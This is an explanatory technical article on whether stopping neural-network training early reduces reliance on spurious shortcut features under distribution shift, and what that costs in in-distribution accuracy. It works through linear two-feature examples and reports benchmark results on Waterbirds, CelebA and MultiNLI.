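# Early stopping as a remedy for shortcut learning under distribution shift, and its cost to in-distribution accuracy

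## Shortcuts, early stopping and the two accuracies

Early stopping means ending a machine-learning model's training before the training error has finished falling, or letting training continue but keeping a copy of the model from an earlier point. Neural-network researchers have used it since at least 1989 against overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training examples and then does worse on new ones. Shortcut learning is a different failure, in which a model does well on new examples that resemble the training data but breaks down when the data change. Since a model may learn some features earlier in training than others, stopping early might keep it relying on features that remain useful after the change. This sometimes works, though it can lower accuracy on data like the training data. In other settings it makes the shortcut problem worse.

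### A bird classifier that reads the background

Suppose you train a network to sort photographs into waterbirds and landbirds, and the scenery matches the bird in 95 percent of the training photographs, with ducks on lakes and sparrows in woods. The network can get most labels right from either the bird or the scenery. The scenery is a *shortcut* (often called a "spurious feature") because it predicts the label in the training data but stops predicting it, or predicts it differently, after the data change. The bird's shape and plumage are the *core feature*, which still predicts the label in the same way after the change. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) turned this example into a benchmark called Waterbirds by pasting photographed birds onto photographed landscapes.

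A shortcut is harder to catch than overfitting because it still works on the fresh samples used in an ordinary test, where an overfitted rule fails. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) showed this with a toy network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location and ignored shape.

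*In-distribution (ID) accuracy* is accuracy on new data from the same distribution as the training data. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy* is accuracy on data from a different one. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022) define shortcut learning as learning a solution that has about the same ID loss as the intended solution but a far higher OOD loss. The intended solution's ID loss can be slightly higher, though, because it ignores information that is useful in ID data. When the bird is blurred, for example, guessing from the scenery is right 95 percent of the time in ID data, and a model that ignores scenery can't make use of that. Dropping a shortcut by any method may therefore reduce ID accuracy somewhat.

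Ordinary training does little to prevent shortcuts. It minimises the average loss over the training examples, which is called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show waterbirds on land, so those images have about 1.2 percent of the weight in that average. Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train a standard image network until it fitted the training set perfectly. Its ID accuracy was 97.3 percent, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 60.0 percent.

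That second figure is the *worst-group accuracy*, where a group is a combination of label and shortcut value. It serves as a measure of OOD accuracy because overall accuracy cannot fall below it if the new data only mix the same four groups in different proportions. This lower bound does not hold for images from a hospital with a different scanner, for example, because they belong to none of the old groups.

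ID and OOD accuracy usually rise together across different models, often along a nearly straight line. Researchers therefore also measure *effective robustness*, which is how far a model's OOD accuracy exceeds what that line predicts from its ID accuracy. A model can gain effective robustness while losing OOD accuracy if its ID accuracy drops far enough.

### The stopping procedure

The textbook recipe, as Prechelt, in *Early Stopping*, sets it out, has four steps:

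1. Split the available data into a training set and a validation set, for instance two to one.
2. Train on the training set only, and measure the error on the validation set every few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data).
3. Stop as soon as the validation error is higher than at the previous check.
4. Keep the weights from that previous check.

Step 3, which stops training as soon as validation error rises, is too sensitive for practical use. Prechelt plots a validation curve from a small network on a glass-classification task, with 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400. The best stopping point was epoch 205. Stopping just after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, would have saved most of the training time but left validation error 1.1 percent higher.

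The usual fix is a *patience* rule, which ends training only when the validation measurement has gone a set number of epochs, say ten, without a new best. The program saves *checkpoints*, or copies of the weights, during training and restores the best one at the end, so the retained model comes from before the point where training stopped. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, compared this with letting every run go to its full length and picking a checkpoint afterwards, on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets. No single *stopping signal*, the measurement used to choose the checkpoint, was best in every case. Validation accuracy was often a good signal for picking a checkpoint afterwards, but it could leave larger gaps from the best checkpoint when it also controlled the end of training, because a patience rule can end the run before that checkpoint is reached.

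Early stopping assumes, as Prechelt states, that the error on the validation set will be similar to the error in real use. This assumption fails under distribution shift. If the validation photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, 95 percent of the validation birds also appear in matching scenery, so a classifier that relies on the scenery scores well at every check.

### Why stopping early acts like a penalty

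The mathematics is simplest for a quadratic loss and one weight. Let w* be the weight that fits the training data best, and let s be the curvature of the loss, so that the loss is (s/2)(w − w*)² plus a constant. In linear regression s is the variance of the (centred) inputs along the direction in question. Gradient descent with very small steps, or *gradient flow*, starting from zero, follows

dw/dt = s(w* − w), which gives w(t) = (1 − exp(−st)) w*.

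After time t, the model has fitted the fraction 1 − exp(−st) of that direction. With many weights, the same formula holds separately for each principal direction of the data, with a different s for each. The model fits high-variance directions faster than low-variance ones.

Ridge regression trains to the end but adds a penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights. Minimising s(w − w*)² + λw² gives w = s/(s + λ) · w*, which also shrinks low-variance directions the most. With λ = 1/t, ridge regression and gradient flow stopped at time t give similar weights. When st is 0.1, gradient flow has fitted 9.5 percent of w* and ridge 9.1 percent; at st = 1 the figures are 63 and 50 percent; at st = 10 they are nearly 100 and 91 percent. Stopping at time t is thus roughly the same as training to the end with λ = 1/t, so stopping sooner corresponds to a heavier penalty.

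The two curves match only roughly, and Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, point out that no choice of λ makes them agree for every s at once. But they prove that with λ = 1/t, the expected squared error of the stopped model's weights is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge, whatever the features. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, extend the comparison of prediction error. They show that the error of suitably stopped gradient descent is always at most a constant factor worse than ridge's, while on some problems even the best-tuned ridge falls further behind gradient descent as the sample grows. For smooth convex losses in general, *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) shows that the angle between the stopped and penalised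 solutions is at most 45 degrees, and that the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415. The losses of deep networks are not convex, so for them these results are only a guide.

Early stopping's filter sorts directions by their variance in the training data, regardless of whether a direction still predicts the label after a shift. Stopping early therefore holds back a shortcut that lies in a low-variance direction, but leaves a model that relies mostly on the shortcut if it lies in a high-variance one.

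### What an early checkpoint costs

People use the name "early stopping" for two practices that affect ID accuracy differently. One is to keep the checkpoint with the highest ID validation accuracy, which by construction sacrifices no ID accuracy, apart from the noise in a finite validation set. The other is to keep an earlier checkpoint because its OOD accuracy is better, which means accepting lower ID accuracy.

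Write A(k) for the ID accuracy of checkpoint k. The *ID cost* of keeping checkpoint k is

max A(j) − A(k), with the maximum over every checkpoint j of the full run,

in percentage points. To take invented numbers, if ID accuracy peaks at 97 percent in epoch 60 and the developer keeps epoch 10, at 94 percent, the ID cost is 3 points. The choice of baseline matters. A comparison with the *final* checkpoint can make the cost look smaller, or even negative, if the model overfitted after its peak. Cutting the run short hides the cost too, since the peak may never have arrived.

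How much in-distribution accuracy early stopping is likely to lose depends on when that accuracy peaks during training. In the classical picture it peaks early, because the model first learns what the examples share, then starts to fit mislabelled ones, and its accuracy on new data declines. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová tested this picture in October 2026, in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, under conditions that should favour it. They trained networks on images of 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, plus 1,400 automobiles, each randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". Because the automobile labels are random, a network can only memorise them. The test set was 2,000 new images of cats and dogs.

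Shallow networks and networks with frozen random features showed the classical pattern of test error rising again as they memorised the automobiles. The larger and deeper convolutional networks instead reached their best test error after fitting every random label, and it then barely changed over 1,500 epochs. The result held with a different loss, image augmentation and a learning-rate schedule. It was somewhat weaker when extra cats and dogs were given the random labels instead of automobiles. In that case, the performance of some architectures trained on squared error still declined visibly late in training.

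Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also solve a simpler case exactly, and it explains how this can happen at all. The learner is a kernel method, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. A fraction ε of the labels are coin flips and the rest follow one linear rule. The kernel has a linear part of strength μ₁, which learns the rule, and a higher-order part of strength μ⋆, which supplies the capacity to memorise. Without any explicit penalty, early stopping lowers test error exactly when

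μ₁/μ⋆ > [π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2).

The threshold on the right-hand side is about 1.03 when 10 percent of labels are random and 0.83 when 20 percent are, so more noise makes early stopping useful for more kernels. The threshold does not depend on the amount of data. For kernels above it, the directions that are slowest to fit also have the most noise relative to the rule, and early stopping leaves them out. For kernels at or below it, test error keeps falling until the training set is fit perfectly, including the random labels. A kernel exactly at the threshold, trained to the end, has lower test error than any other kernel in the family at any stopping time. The theory does not show that deep networks end up near the threshold, and why they behave as they do is still an open question.

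These experiments involve no shortcut and no distribution shift, so they provide no evidence about OOD accuracy. They do give reason to doubt that early stopping can reduce shortcut use without lowering ID accuracy. If a large network's ID accuracy climbs and then stays flat, stopping somewhere on the flat part neither raises nor lowers it. But a checkpoint early enough to differ in its use of a shortcut may well fall during the climb, when ID accuracy is still lower.

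### Presence and use

A bird classifier that fails on ducks in woods may lack a usable representation of ducks, or it may represent them well but rely more on the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, distinguished these cases by testing Waterbirds classifiers on the same birds with the backgrounds replaced by plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8 to 93.7 percent, and from 38.4 to 94 percent for a network trained only on birds against matching backgrounds. These networks had learned the core feature, but their final layers gave too much weight to the background.

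The standard test for whether a feature is present in a network's internal activations is a *linear probe*, a linear classifier trained to predict the feature from those activations while the network is frozen. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) describes probes as measuring how linearly separable the classes are at a given layer, without affecting the network's training. A closely related method retrains only the network's last layer on data in which all groups are equally common.

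Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used that second method to test which of the two things early stopping changes. They studied ERM and methods that use group labels, such as *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average. For several of the group-label methods, early stopping made a large difference to worst-group accuracy, but after last-layer retraining, early and late checkpoints performed about equally well. They suggest that late in training a network may put more weight on the shortcut while keeping the same information about the core feature. If so, early stopping protects the *use* of the core feature, and a developer with some balanced data could train to the end and then retrain the last layer.

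Waterbirds is a weak test of this, however. Izmailov and colleagues used a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With only a new last layer, it reached 88.2 percent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and training its features on Waterbirds raised that to 92.9 percent. The network had most of the core feature from the start, so early stopping had little to preserve. Networks trained from scratch can do worse. Kirichenko and colleagues paired handwritten digits, as the shortcut, with pictures of cars and trucks, as the core feature. They could decode the core feature well when the digit matched the label 95 or 99 percent of the time, but not when it always matched.

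Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found no general rule that networks learn the core feature and the shortcut in separate phases, which would allow training to be stopped in between. In their synthetic tasks, separate sets of neurons came to encode the two features, often over the same stretch of training, and the shortcut stayed in the representation after the network had fully learned the core feature.

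A successful probe shows that a feature is available to the network, but the network may never use it, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this on a language model by altering two sets of internal features, those a probe weighted most heavily and those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Many of the features the probe used did not drive the answer. Testing whether a classifier relies on the scenery requires changing the scenery and checking whether the answer changes.

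## A two-feature model in which stopping early helps, and one in which it hurts

In a model with two inputs, you can work out by hand what happens when the shortcut changes. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has a core feature x_c and a shortcut x_s, each with a fixed magnitude and a sign that matches the label with some probability. Given the label, the two signs are independent. The model predicts y as the sign of w_c·x_c + w_s·x_s.

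It learns by linear regression on the label, and both weights start at zero. Under gradient flow on half the squared error, the weights follow

dw/dt = E[xy] − E[xxᵀ]w.

The first term is how strongly each feature varies with the label, and the second subtracts what the current weights already account for. For small steps, t is the learning rate times the number of steps, so t = 1 means 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

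A feature's *contribution* to the output is its size times its weight. When the two features' signs disagree, the one with the larger contribution determines the model's answer, so the model's accuracy equals that feature's accuracy. In the OOD test, a coin flip sets the shortcut's sign.

### Example A: the core feature leads, then the shortcut overtakes it

Give the core feature size 3 and a sign that is right 85 percent of the time. Give the shortcut size 1 and a sign that is right 95 percent of the time. Then E[x_c·y] = 3 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 2.1 and E[x_s·y] = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The mean squares are 9 and 1, and E[x_c·x_s] = 3 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 1.89. The equations are

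dw_c/dt = 2.1 − 9w_c − 1.89w_s
dw_s/dt = 0.9 − 1.89w_c − w_s.

At the very start both weights are zero, so the core's contribution grows at a rate of 3 × 2.1 = 6.3 and the shortcut's at 0.9. The core is ahead by a factor of seven. The full solution has one fast and one slow part, because the data have variance 9.42 along one principal direction and 0.576 along the other:

core contribution = 0.698(1 − e^(−9.42t)) − 0.477(1 − e^(−0.576t))
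shortcut contribution = 0.052(1 − e^(−9.42t)) + 0.709(1 − e^(−0.576t)).

The core's contribution peaks at 0.58 when t is 0.36 and the shortcut's is 0.18. It then falls because the shortcut predicts much of what the core does, with fewer errors, so the regression shifts weight from the core to the shortcut. The two contributions are equal, at 0.44, when t is about 1.36. At convergence the core's contribution is 0.22 and the shortcut's is 0.76.

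Until t = 1.36 the model's predictions follow the core feature, and its accuracy is 85 percent whether or not the shortcut still predicts the label. Afterwards its accuracy is 95 percent in distribution and 50 percent when the shortcut is randomised. Keeping a checkpoint from before t = 1.36 instead of a later one therefore lowers in-distribution accuracy by 10 points and raises accuracy under the shift by 35 points.

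The two features disagree on 18.5 percent of ID examples, and the shortcut is right on 77 percent of those. Any model that follows the core feature when they disagree therefore loses the same 10 points of ID accuracy.

Accuracy also doesn't show how early the damage begins. With the shortcut randomised, the squared error is lowest at t = 0.25, where it is 0.55. It has risen to 0.77 by the crossing, when accuracy has only just started to fall, and it ends at 1.32, compared with 1 for a model that always outputs zero.

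### Example B: the shortcut leads, then the core feature overtakes it

Now let the core sign always be right, with size 1, and let the shortcut be right 90 percent of the time, with size 3. The equations become

dw_c/dt = 1 − w_c − 2.4w_s
dw_s/dt = 2.4 − 2.4w_c − 9w_s.

This time the shortcut's contribution starts out growing at 3 × 2.4 = 7.2, against 1 for the core. The solution is

core contribution = 1 − 0.929e^(−0.335t) − 0.071e^(−9.66t)
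shortcut contribution = 0.772(e^(−0.335t) − e^(−9.66t)).

The shortcut's contribution peaks at 0.66, again at t = 0.36, when the core's is 0.17. Both equal 0.45 when t is about 1.58. After that, the shortcut's contribution falls to 0 and the core's rises to 1, which is the exact solution because the core feature equals the label.

Before the crossing, the model scores 90 percent on ID data and 50 percent on OOD data, where the shortcut is randomised. After the crossing, it scores 100 percent on both. Stopping before the crossing therefore lowers ID accuracy by 10 points and OOD accuracy by 50.

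The ID curves of the two examples look almost alike. Each is flat, then jumps by ten points somewhere around t = 1.5. A developer with only ID validation data could not tell from the curve whether the jump was the model discovering the core feature or abandoning it. A patience rule on validation accuracy might well end both runs on the first plateau, which would be good luck in example A and a disaster in example B. (Validation loss falls throughout in both, so a patience rule on the loss would not stop there.)

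### Which feature comes first, and which one wins

The two examples are cases of a general rule. Write a for a feature's size, p for how often its sign is right, and q = 2p − 1. At the start, its contribution grows at the rate a²q. At convergence, the shortcut's contribution is

q_s(1 − q_c²) / (1 − q_c²q_s²),

and the core's is the same expression with the subscripts swapped. The sizes have dropped out. Size helps decide which feature leads early on, but the more reliable feature always wins in the end. Swapping the sizes in each example gives two further cases, in which the same feature leads from start to finish.

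| Core feature | Shortcut | Early accuracy, ID / shortcut randomised | Late accuracy, ID / shortcut randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% right, size 3 (A) | 95% right, size 1 | 85 / 85 | 95 / 50 |
| 85% right, size 1 | 95% right, size 3 | 95 / 50 | 95 / 50 |
| 100% right, size 1 (B) | 90% right, size 3 | 90 / 50 | 100 / 100 |
| 100% right, size 3 | 90% right, size 1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

Early stopping changes accuracy only in the rows where the feature that contributes most changes during training. It helps if the model learns the core feature first and the shortcut carries information about ID labels that the core feature lacks. Under the formula, the shortcut's final contribution is zero only if the core feature is always right or the shortcut is pure noise. Otherwise, some reliance on the shortcut minimises ID error, and training to the end will produce it.

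Published conditions for which feature is learned first have the same form. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a network with one part for each feature and finds that the shortcut part learns faster at the start when β^s(2α − 1) > β^c, where β^s and β^c are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and α is how often the shortcut matches the label. The core strength β^c is not multiplied by a factor for unreliability, which fits a core feature that always matches the label, as in example B.

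The number of examples that share a feature can affect how fast a network learns it, as the feature's size does in these examples. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study linear networks on clustered data, with most examples in clusters that share the shortcut. Directions that point toward heavily populated clusters have larger eigenvalues, and the network fits them faster. In small convolutional networks trained on Waterbirds, the components with the largest eigenvalues concentrated on the background. On data like that, you would expect the network to learn the shortcut first.

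Whether the core then catches up depends partly on how spread out the clusters are. For clusters at right angles to each other, all with variance σ² and centres at distance 1 from the origin, the formula of Lim and colleagues gives a cluster holding a share π of the data a final weight of π/(σ² + π). With shares of 45 and 5 percent and σ² = 0.01, the weights are nearly even, at 0.98 and 0.83. With σ² = 1, they are 0.31 and 0.05, and the large cluster dominates however long training continues.

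The same two cases arise when the amount of data varies instead of the training time. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats a learner as a compressor that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe its model and to encode the labels using the model's predictions. If the core rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per label, it gives the shorter total beyond 10,000 examples, so more data helps. But some shortcuts are more complicated than the core feature. The paper's benchmark includes watermarks from a bank of random patterns, which a network can exploit only by memorising them. In that case the learner should start with the core feature and move to the watermarks once it has enough data for the savings on labels to exceed the extra bits needed to describe them, so less data can mean a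 more robust model. The core rule gives the shortest total between the two thresholds. This suggests that the pattern is not peculiar to linear regression, although it is not a theorem about stopping times.

### Two timescales in high dimensions

In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) solve a version of example B with many inputs. The data form two round clouds of points, centred at opposite positions. In both clouds, a point's true label depends on which side of the same plane it lies. The plane is slightly tilted relative to the line between the clouds, so one cloud has mostly positive labels and the other mostly negative ones. Cloud membership is therefore a shortcut, and the plane is the core rule. A linear classifier trains on squared error and sees each example once.

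As the number of inputs grows, the random path of training converges to a deterministic one with an exact solution. With equal variance in both clouds, two timescales matter here:

shortcut: 1/(η(v + Δ))
core: 1/(ηΔ).

η is the learning rate (twice the usual one, in this paper's convention), v is the squared distance of each cloud's centre from the origin, and Δ is the variance within a cloud in any one direction. The formulas are less exotic than they look. Along the line that joins the clouds the data have variance v + Δ, in every other direction they have variance Δ, and gradient descent fits high-variance directions first.

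Jain and colleagues plot the case v = 16, Δ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, in which the shortcut classifies 90 percent of examples correctly. The shortcut's timescale is 1/(0.5 × 16.1) = 0.124 and the core's is 1/(0.5 × 0.1) = 20, which is 161 times longer. Time here is the number of examples divided by the number of inputs, so with 1,000 inputs the classifier learns the shortcut after roughly 124 examples and the rule after on the order of 20,000. In between, its weights point almost exactly along the line joining the clouds, before turning to match the true rule almost exactly by the end.

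The shortcut loses its influence in a slightly different way than in example B. The component of the weights along the line between the clouds rises to its limit and stays there, but it matters less over time because the other weights grow.

Since v + Δ is larger than Δ, the shortcut always comes first in this model, and example A cannot occur. The model explains well why an early checkpoint can be the wrong one, but it can't predict when stopping early would help.

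Jain and colleagues find that when the two clouds represent groups of people, each with its own rule, the classifier may favour one group early in training and the other later. In some settings, the favoured group switches twice. They saw a reversal in a two-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The network first did better on a group of brighter images and later on the darker group, which made up 80 percent of the data. The worst-performing group at an early checkpoint may therefore not be the worst-performing group at the end of training.

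### The penalty with the best ID loss

Both worked examples assume unlimited data, so they leave out the ordinary reason for stopping early, which is noise in a finite training set. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, put it back. They study ridge regression on inputs made of a core part x and a scenery part b. The label g is a linear function of x plus random noise, and the scenery matters only because it is correlated with x. They measure shortcut use by the covariance

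C = Cov(f(x̃, b), g),

where f is the trained model and x̃ is a core part from an unrelated example. In terms of birds, you cut out the duck, paste some random bird onto the same lake, and check whether the model's output still varies with the label of the duck. For a model that ignores scenery, C is zero.

With no penalty and more examples than inputs, the expected value of C is zero, because least squares recovers the true weights on average and the true weights on the scenery are zero. A penalty discourages large weights, so the model shifts some of the weight that belongs on the core to the correlated scenery. As the penalty grows, C rises from zero to a peak and eventually falls back toward zero, but only because the model's outputs shrink to nothing.

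Their main trade-off theorem assumes that the core inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and that examples greatly outnumber inputs. Under those conditions, the penalty with the best ID loss lies where C is positive and still increasing. A penalty slightly smaller than that reduces shortcut use but makes ID loss slightly worse.

A concrete case makes the sizes visible. Suppose every input has variance 1 and each core input has a correlation of 0.8 with one scenery input. The formula for C then reduces to

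C = 0.64τ / ((1 + τ)² − 0.64),

where τ is an effective penalty, slightly larger than the actual one when data are plentiful. C is 0.02 at τ = 0.01, reaches its maximum of 0.20 at τ = 0.6, and is back to 0.05 at τ = 10. With 20 training examples per input and label noise of variance 1, the ID squared error is lowest near τ = 0.05, where C is 0.07.

Stopping at time t acts roughly like a penalty of 1/t, so reading the curve from right to left traces a training run. Shortcut use rises until t is near 2 and then falls. ID error is lowest near t = 20. Training past that point keeps reducing shortcut use but raises ID squared error from 1.046 to 1.053 by the end. In example A, by contrast, stopping too soon raised ID error. The results differ because Bombari and Mondelli assume that the scenery contains no information about the label that the core part lacks, whereas in example A the shortcut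 is right in many of the cases where the core feature is wrong.

Less shortcut use does not guarantee better OOD performance. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, for outputs and labels of mean zero and variance one, OOD loss is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), which is only 0.04 at C = 0.2. Other errors can grow while C shrinks, as they do in the case just described. If the scenery becomes independent of the core part, the same large-sample theory gives a squared error of about 1.12 at the best ID penalty and 1.15 with no penalty. Without the penalty, the weights are less biased toward the scenery but noisier. The best penalty under shift depends on the shift and on the true weights. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) describes it as typically smaller than the best ID penalty when the shift changes it.

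A ridge penalty can increase the weight on a shortcut. In the case above, the shortcut inputs' weights are zero without a penalty, and at τ = 0.6 each is a quarter of the true weight on its matching core input. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) states that ridge never increases the weight on a shortcut, which can't hold in general, though the paper is right that ridge can also suppress causal features. Its argument shows that ridge shrinks the weights along the principal directions of the data, but a shortcut that is correlated with the core feature is not a principal direction by itself.

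### Limits of linear models

The shortcut disappears completely in example B because the loss is squared error. Classifiers usually train on logistic loss, which keeps falling as the outputs grow, so the weights grow without limit when the data are separable. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) analyses the same four-point task under logistic loss and the closely related exponential loss, and shows that the shortcut's contribution relative to the core's shrinks only as 1/ln t, and more slowly the more reliable the shortcut is.

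Under the exponential loss, the shortcut's contribution stops changing when the gradient from the examples it gets right cancels the gradient from those it gets wrong. This happens at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), or 1.10 for a shortcut that is right 90 percent of the time. The core's contribution keeps growing like ln t, so halving the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the core's requires squaring the training time t, for example from 100 to 10,000. The model gets every example right long before that, but it remains vulnerable if the shortcut becomes stronger after the shift, as when a coloured background becomes brighter.

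In other datasets, the classifier keeps relying on the shortcut no matter how long it trains. Nagarajan and colleagues found that on handwritten digits, a linear classifier needs larger weights to separate a large set of examples than a small one. Gradient descent on logistic loss tends in the long run toward the separator with the smallest weights. Using the shortcut for the majority and the core feature only for the few exceptions takes smaller weights than using the core feature for everything, so training favors the shortcut even though the core feature could classify every example. There may be no good time to stop early either.

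In the two-feature model, the features' sizes affect the course of training but not the final solution. In networks with hidden layers, the early advantage of a larger feature can become permanent. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, tested the effect of size by amplifying the shortcut while keeping it less reliable than the core feature. Linear networks ended up close to the statistically best mix of the two features. Networks with even one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, relied too heavily on the amplified feature. When the core feature was right 90 percent of the time and the shortcut was right 85 percent of the time but 64 times larger, this bias grew as the networks got deeper. A standard image network likewise came to prefer a less reliable object that covered more pixels.

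Bombari and Mondelli reach a similar conclusion by a different method. When they trained wide two-layer networks on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, shortcut use stayed substantial even with almost no explicit ridge penalty, unlike in linear regression. For a simpler model with a random, fixed hidden layer, they prove that the nonlinearity acts as an extra ridge penalty. With 800 inputs, 2,000 examples and a common activation function, this built-in penalty was about 0.05. It remains when the explicit penalty is removed, so training to the end no longer brings C to zero.

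A network that learns its own features can do even worse. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), the core rule is that the label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, so neither input predicts it alone. A third input nearly always matches the label. A two-layer ReLU network learns this third input first, and exponentially fast. It soon classifies most examples confidently, which leaves little error to drive further learning. If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, accuracy on them tends to zero, even after an amount of training that would have been enough to learn the core rule had there been no shortcut. If exceptions stay at a fixed share of the data, simulations suggest that the network eventually learns the core rule but keeps the shortcut in a separate set of neurons.

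## Early stopping with and without group labels on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

In the two-feature model, the effect of stopping early depended on which feature led at the time, and the training objective can change which one leads. Sagawa and colleagues trained an image network on Waterbirds under two objectives. Under group DRO, which uses labels for the four combinations of bird and background, worst-group accuracy was 86.0 percent after one epoch and 76.9 percent after 300. Under ERM, which doesn't use those labels, it was 6.7 percent after one epoch and 60.0 percent after 300. Stopping after one epoch instead of 300 therefore improved worst-group accuracy only when training used group labels.

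### The benchmarks and the group DRO objective

Sagawa and colleagues used two other datasets with the same structure. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities. Gender is the shortcut, because few men in the training set are blond. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the first sentence in a pair entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictions often used negation, so the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became a shortcut to "contradiction".

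| Dataset | Training examples | Groups | Smallest group | Its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 4 | waterbirds on land | 56 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 4 | blond men | 1,387 |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 6 | entailment with a negation word | 1,521 |

In each dataset, the smallest group makes up about one percent of the training data. The Waterbirds validation and test sets show each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, because a test set with the training proportions would contain too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on that group reliably. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight each test group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set, so that the average still describes ID data.

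Let L_g be the average loss in group g and p_g the group's share of the training data. The two objectives are

ERM: minimise Σ p_g L_g

group DRO: minimise max L_g, with the maximum over all groups.

For example, a loss of 5 on waterbirds on land adds 0.06 to the average loss that ERM minimizes. If no other group has a higher loss, the group DRO objective is 5.

Sagawa and colleagues keep a running weight for each group, because an algorithm that jumped to the worst group at every step would be unstable. After drawing an example, the algorithm multiplies the weight of that example's group by an exponential factor that grows with the loss, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. It then takes a gradient step scaled by the group's weight. Groups on which the model does badly gain weight until it improves on them. The algorithm needs a group label for every training example, but the trained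 model can make predictions without one.

### The same stopping time under two objectives

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. They compared long runs, which fitted at least 99 percent of the training examples, with runs of one epoch (three for BERT). Each pair in the table gives the long run first.

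| Dataset and objective | Epochs | Average test accuracy, % | Worst-group test accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ERM | 300 / 1 | 97.3 / 93.8 | 60.0 / 6.7 |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 300 / 1 | 97.4 / 93.2 | 76.9 / 86.0 |
| CelebA, ERM | 50 / 1 | 94.8 / 94.6 | 41.1 / 25.0 |
| CelebA, group DRO | 50 / 1 | 94.7 / 91.8 | 41.1 / 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, ERM | 20 / 3 | 82.5 / 82.8 | 65.7 / 66.0 |
| MultiNLI, group DRO | 20 / 3 | 82.0 / 81.4 | 66.4 / 77.7 |

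With group DRO, stopping early raised worst-group accuracy by 9.1, 47.2 and 11.3 points, and lowered average accuracy by 4.2, 2.9 and 0.6 points. These differences use the final checkpoint as the baseline, so the true ID cost may be slightly higher. (The paper mentions a drop of 1 to 3 percent, but that figure compares group DRO with ERM when both stop early.)

In the ERM rows, which have had less attention, stopping early on Waterbirds made both accuracies worse, as in example B of the two-feature model. One epoch is only 38 gradient steps, in which ERM saw each of the 56 waterbirds on land once. Even in the training data, the network got only 7.1 percent of its worst group right. Waterbirds make up less than a quarter of that data, so for a waterbird on land both the background and the base rate favoured the wrong answer.

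CelebA is the more worrying case for anyone who tracks only ID accuracy. The two ERM runs differ by 0.2 points in average accuracy but by 16 points in worst-group accuracy. A developer who saw that average accuracy had leveled off after one epoch and stopped to save computing time would have lost more than a third of the worst-group accuracy without noticing.

Stopping after one epoch was an arbitrary choice, and ERM might do better with a well-chosen epoch. In a second experiment, Sagawa and colleagues searched over the strength of an L2 penalty (the ridge penalty, applied to a network's weights) and kept the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. ERM's worst-group accuracy then reached 63.7 percent on Waterbirds, 47.8 on CelebA and 66.4 on MultiNLI, which is 3.7, 6.7 and 0.7 points higher than in the long runs, with almost no loss of average accuracy. Group DRO under the same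 search reached 91.4, 88.9 and 77.7. Choosing the epoch well avoids ERM's collapse at epoch one, but still leaves ERM far behind group DRO, which uses group labels in training.

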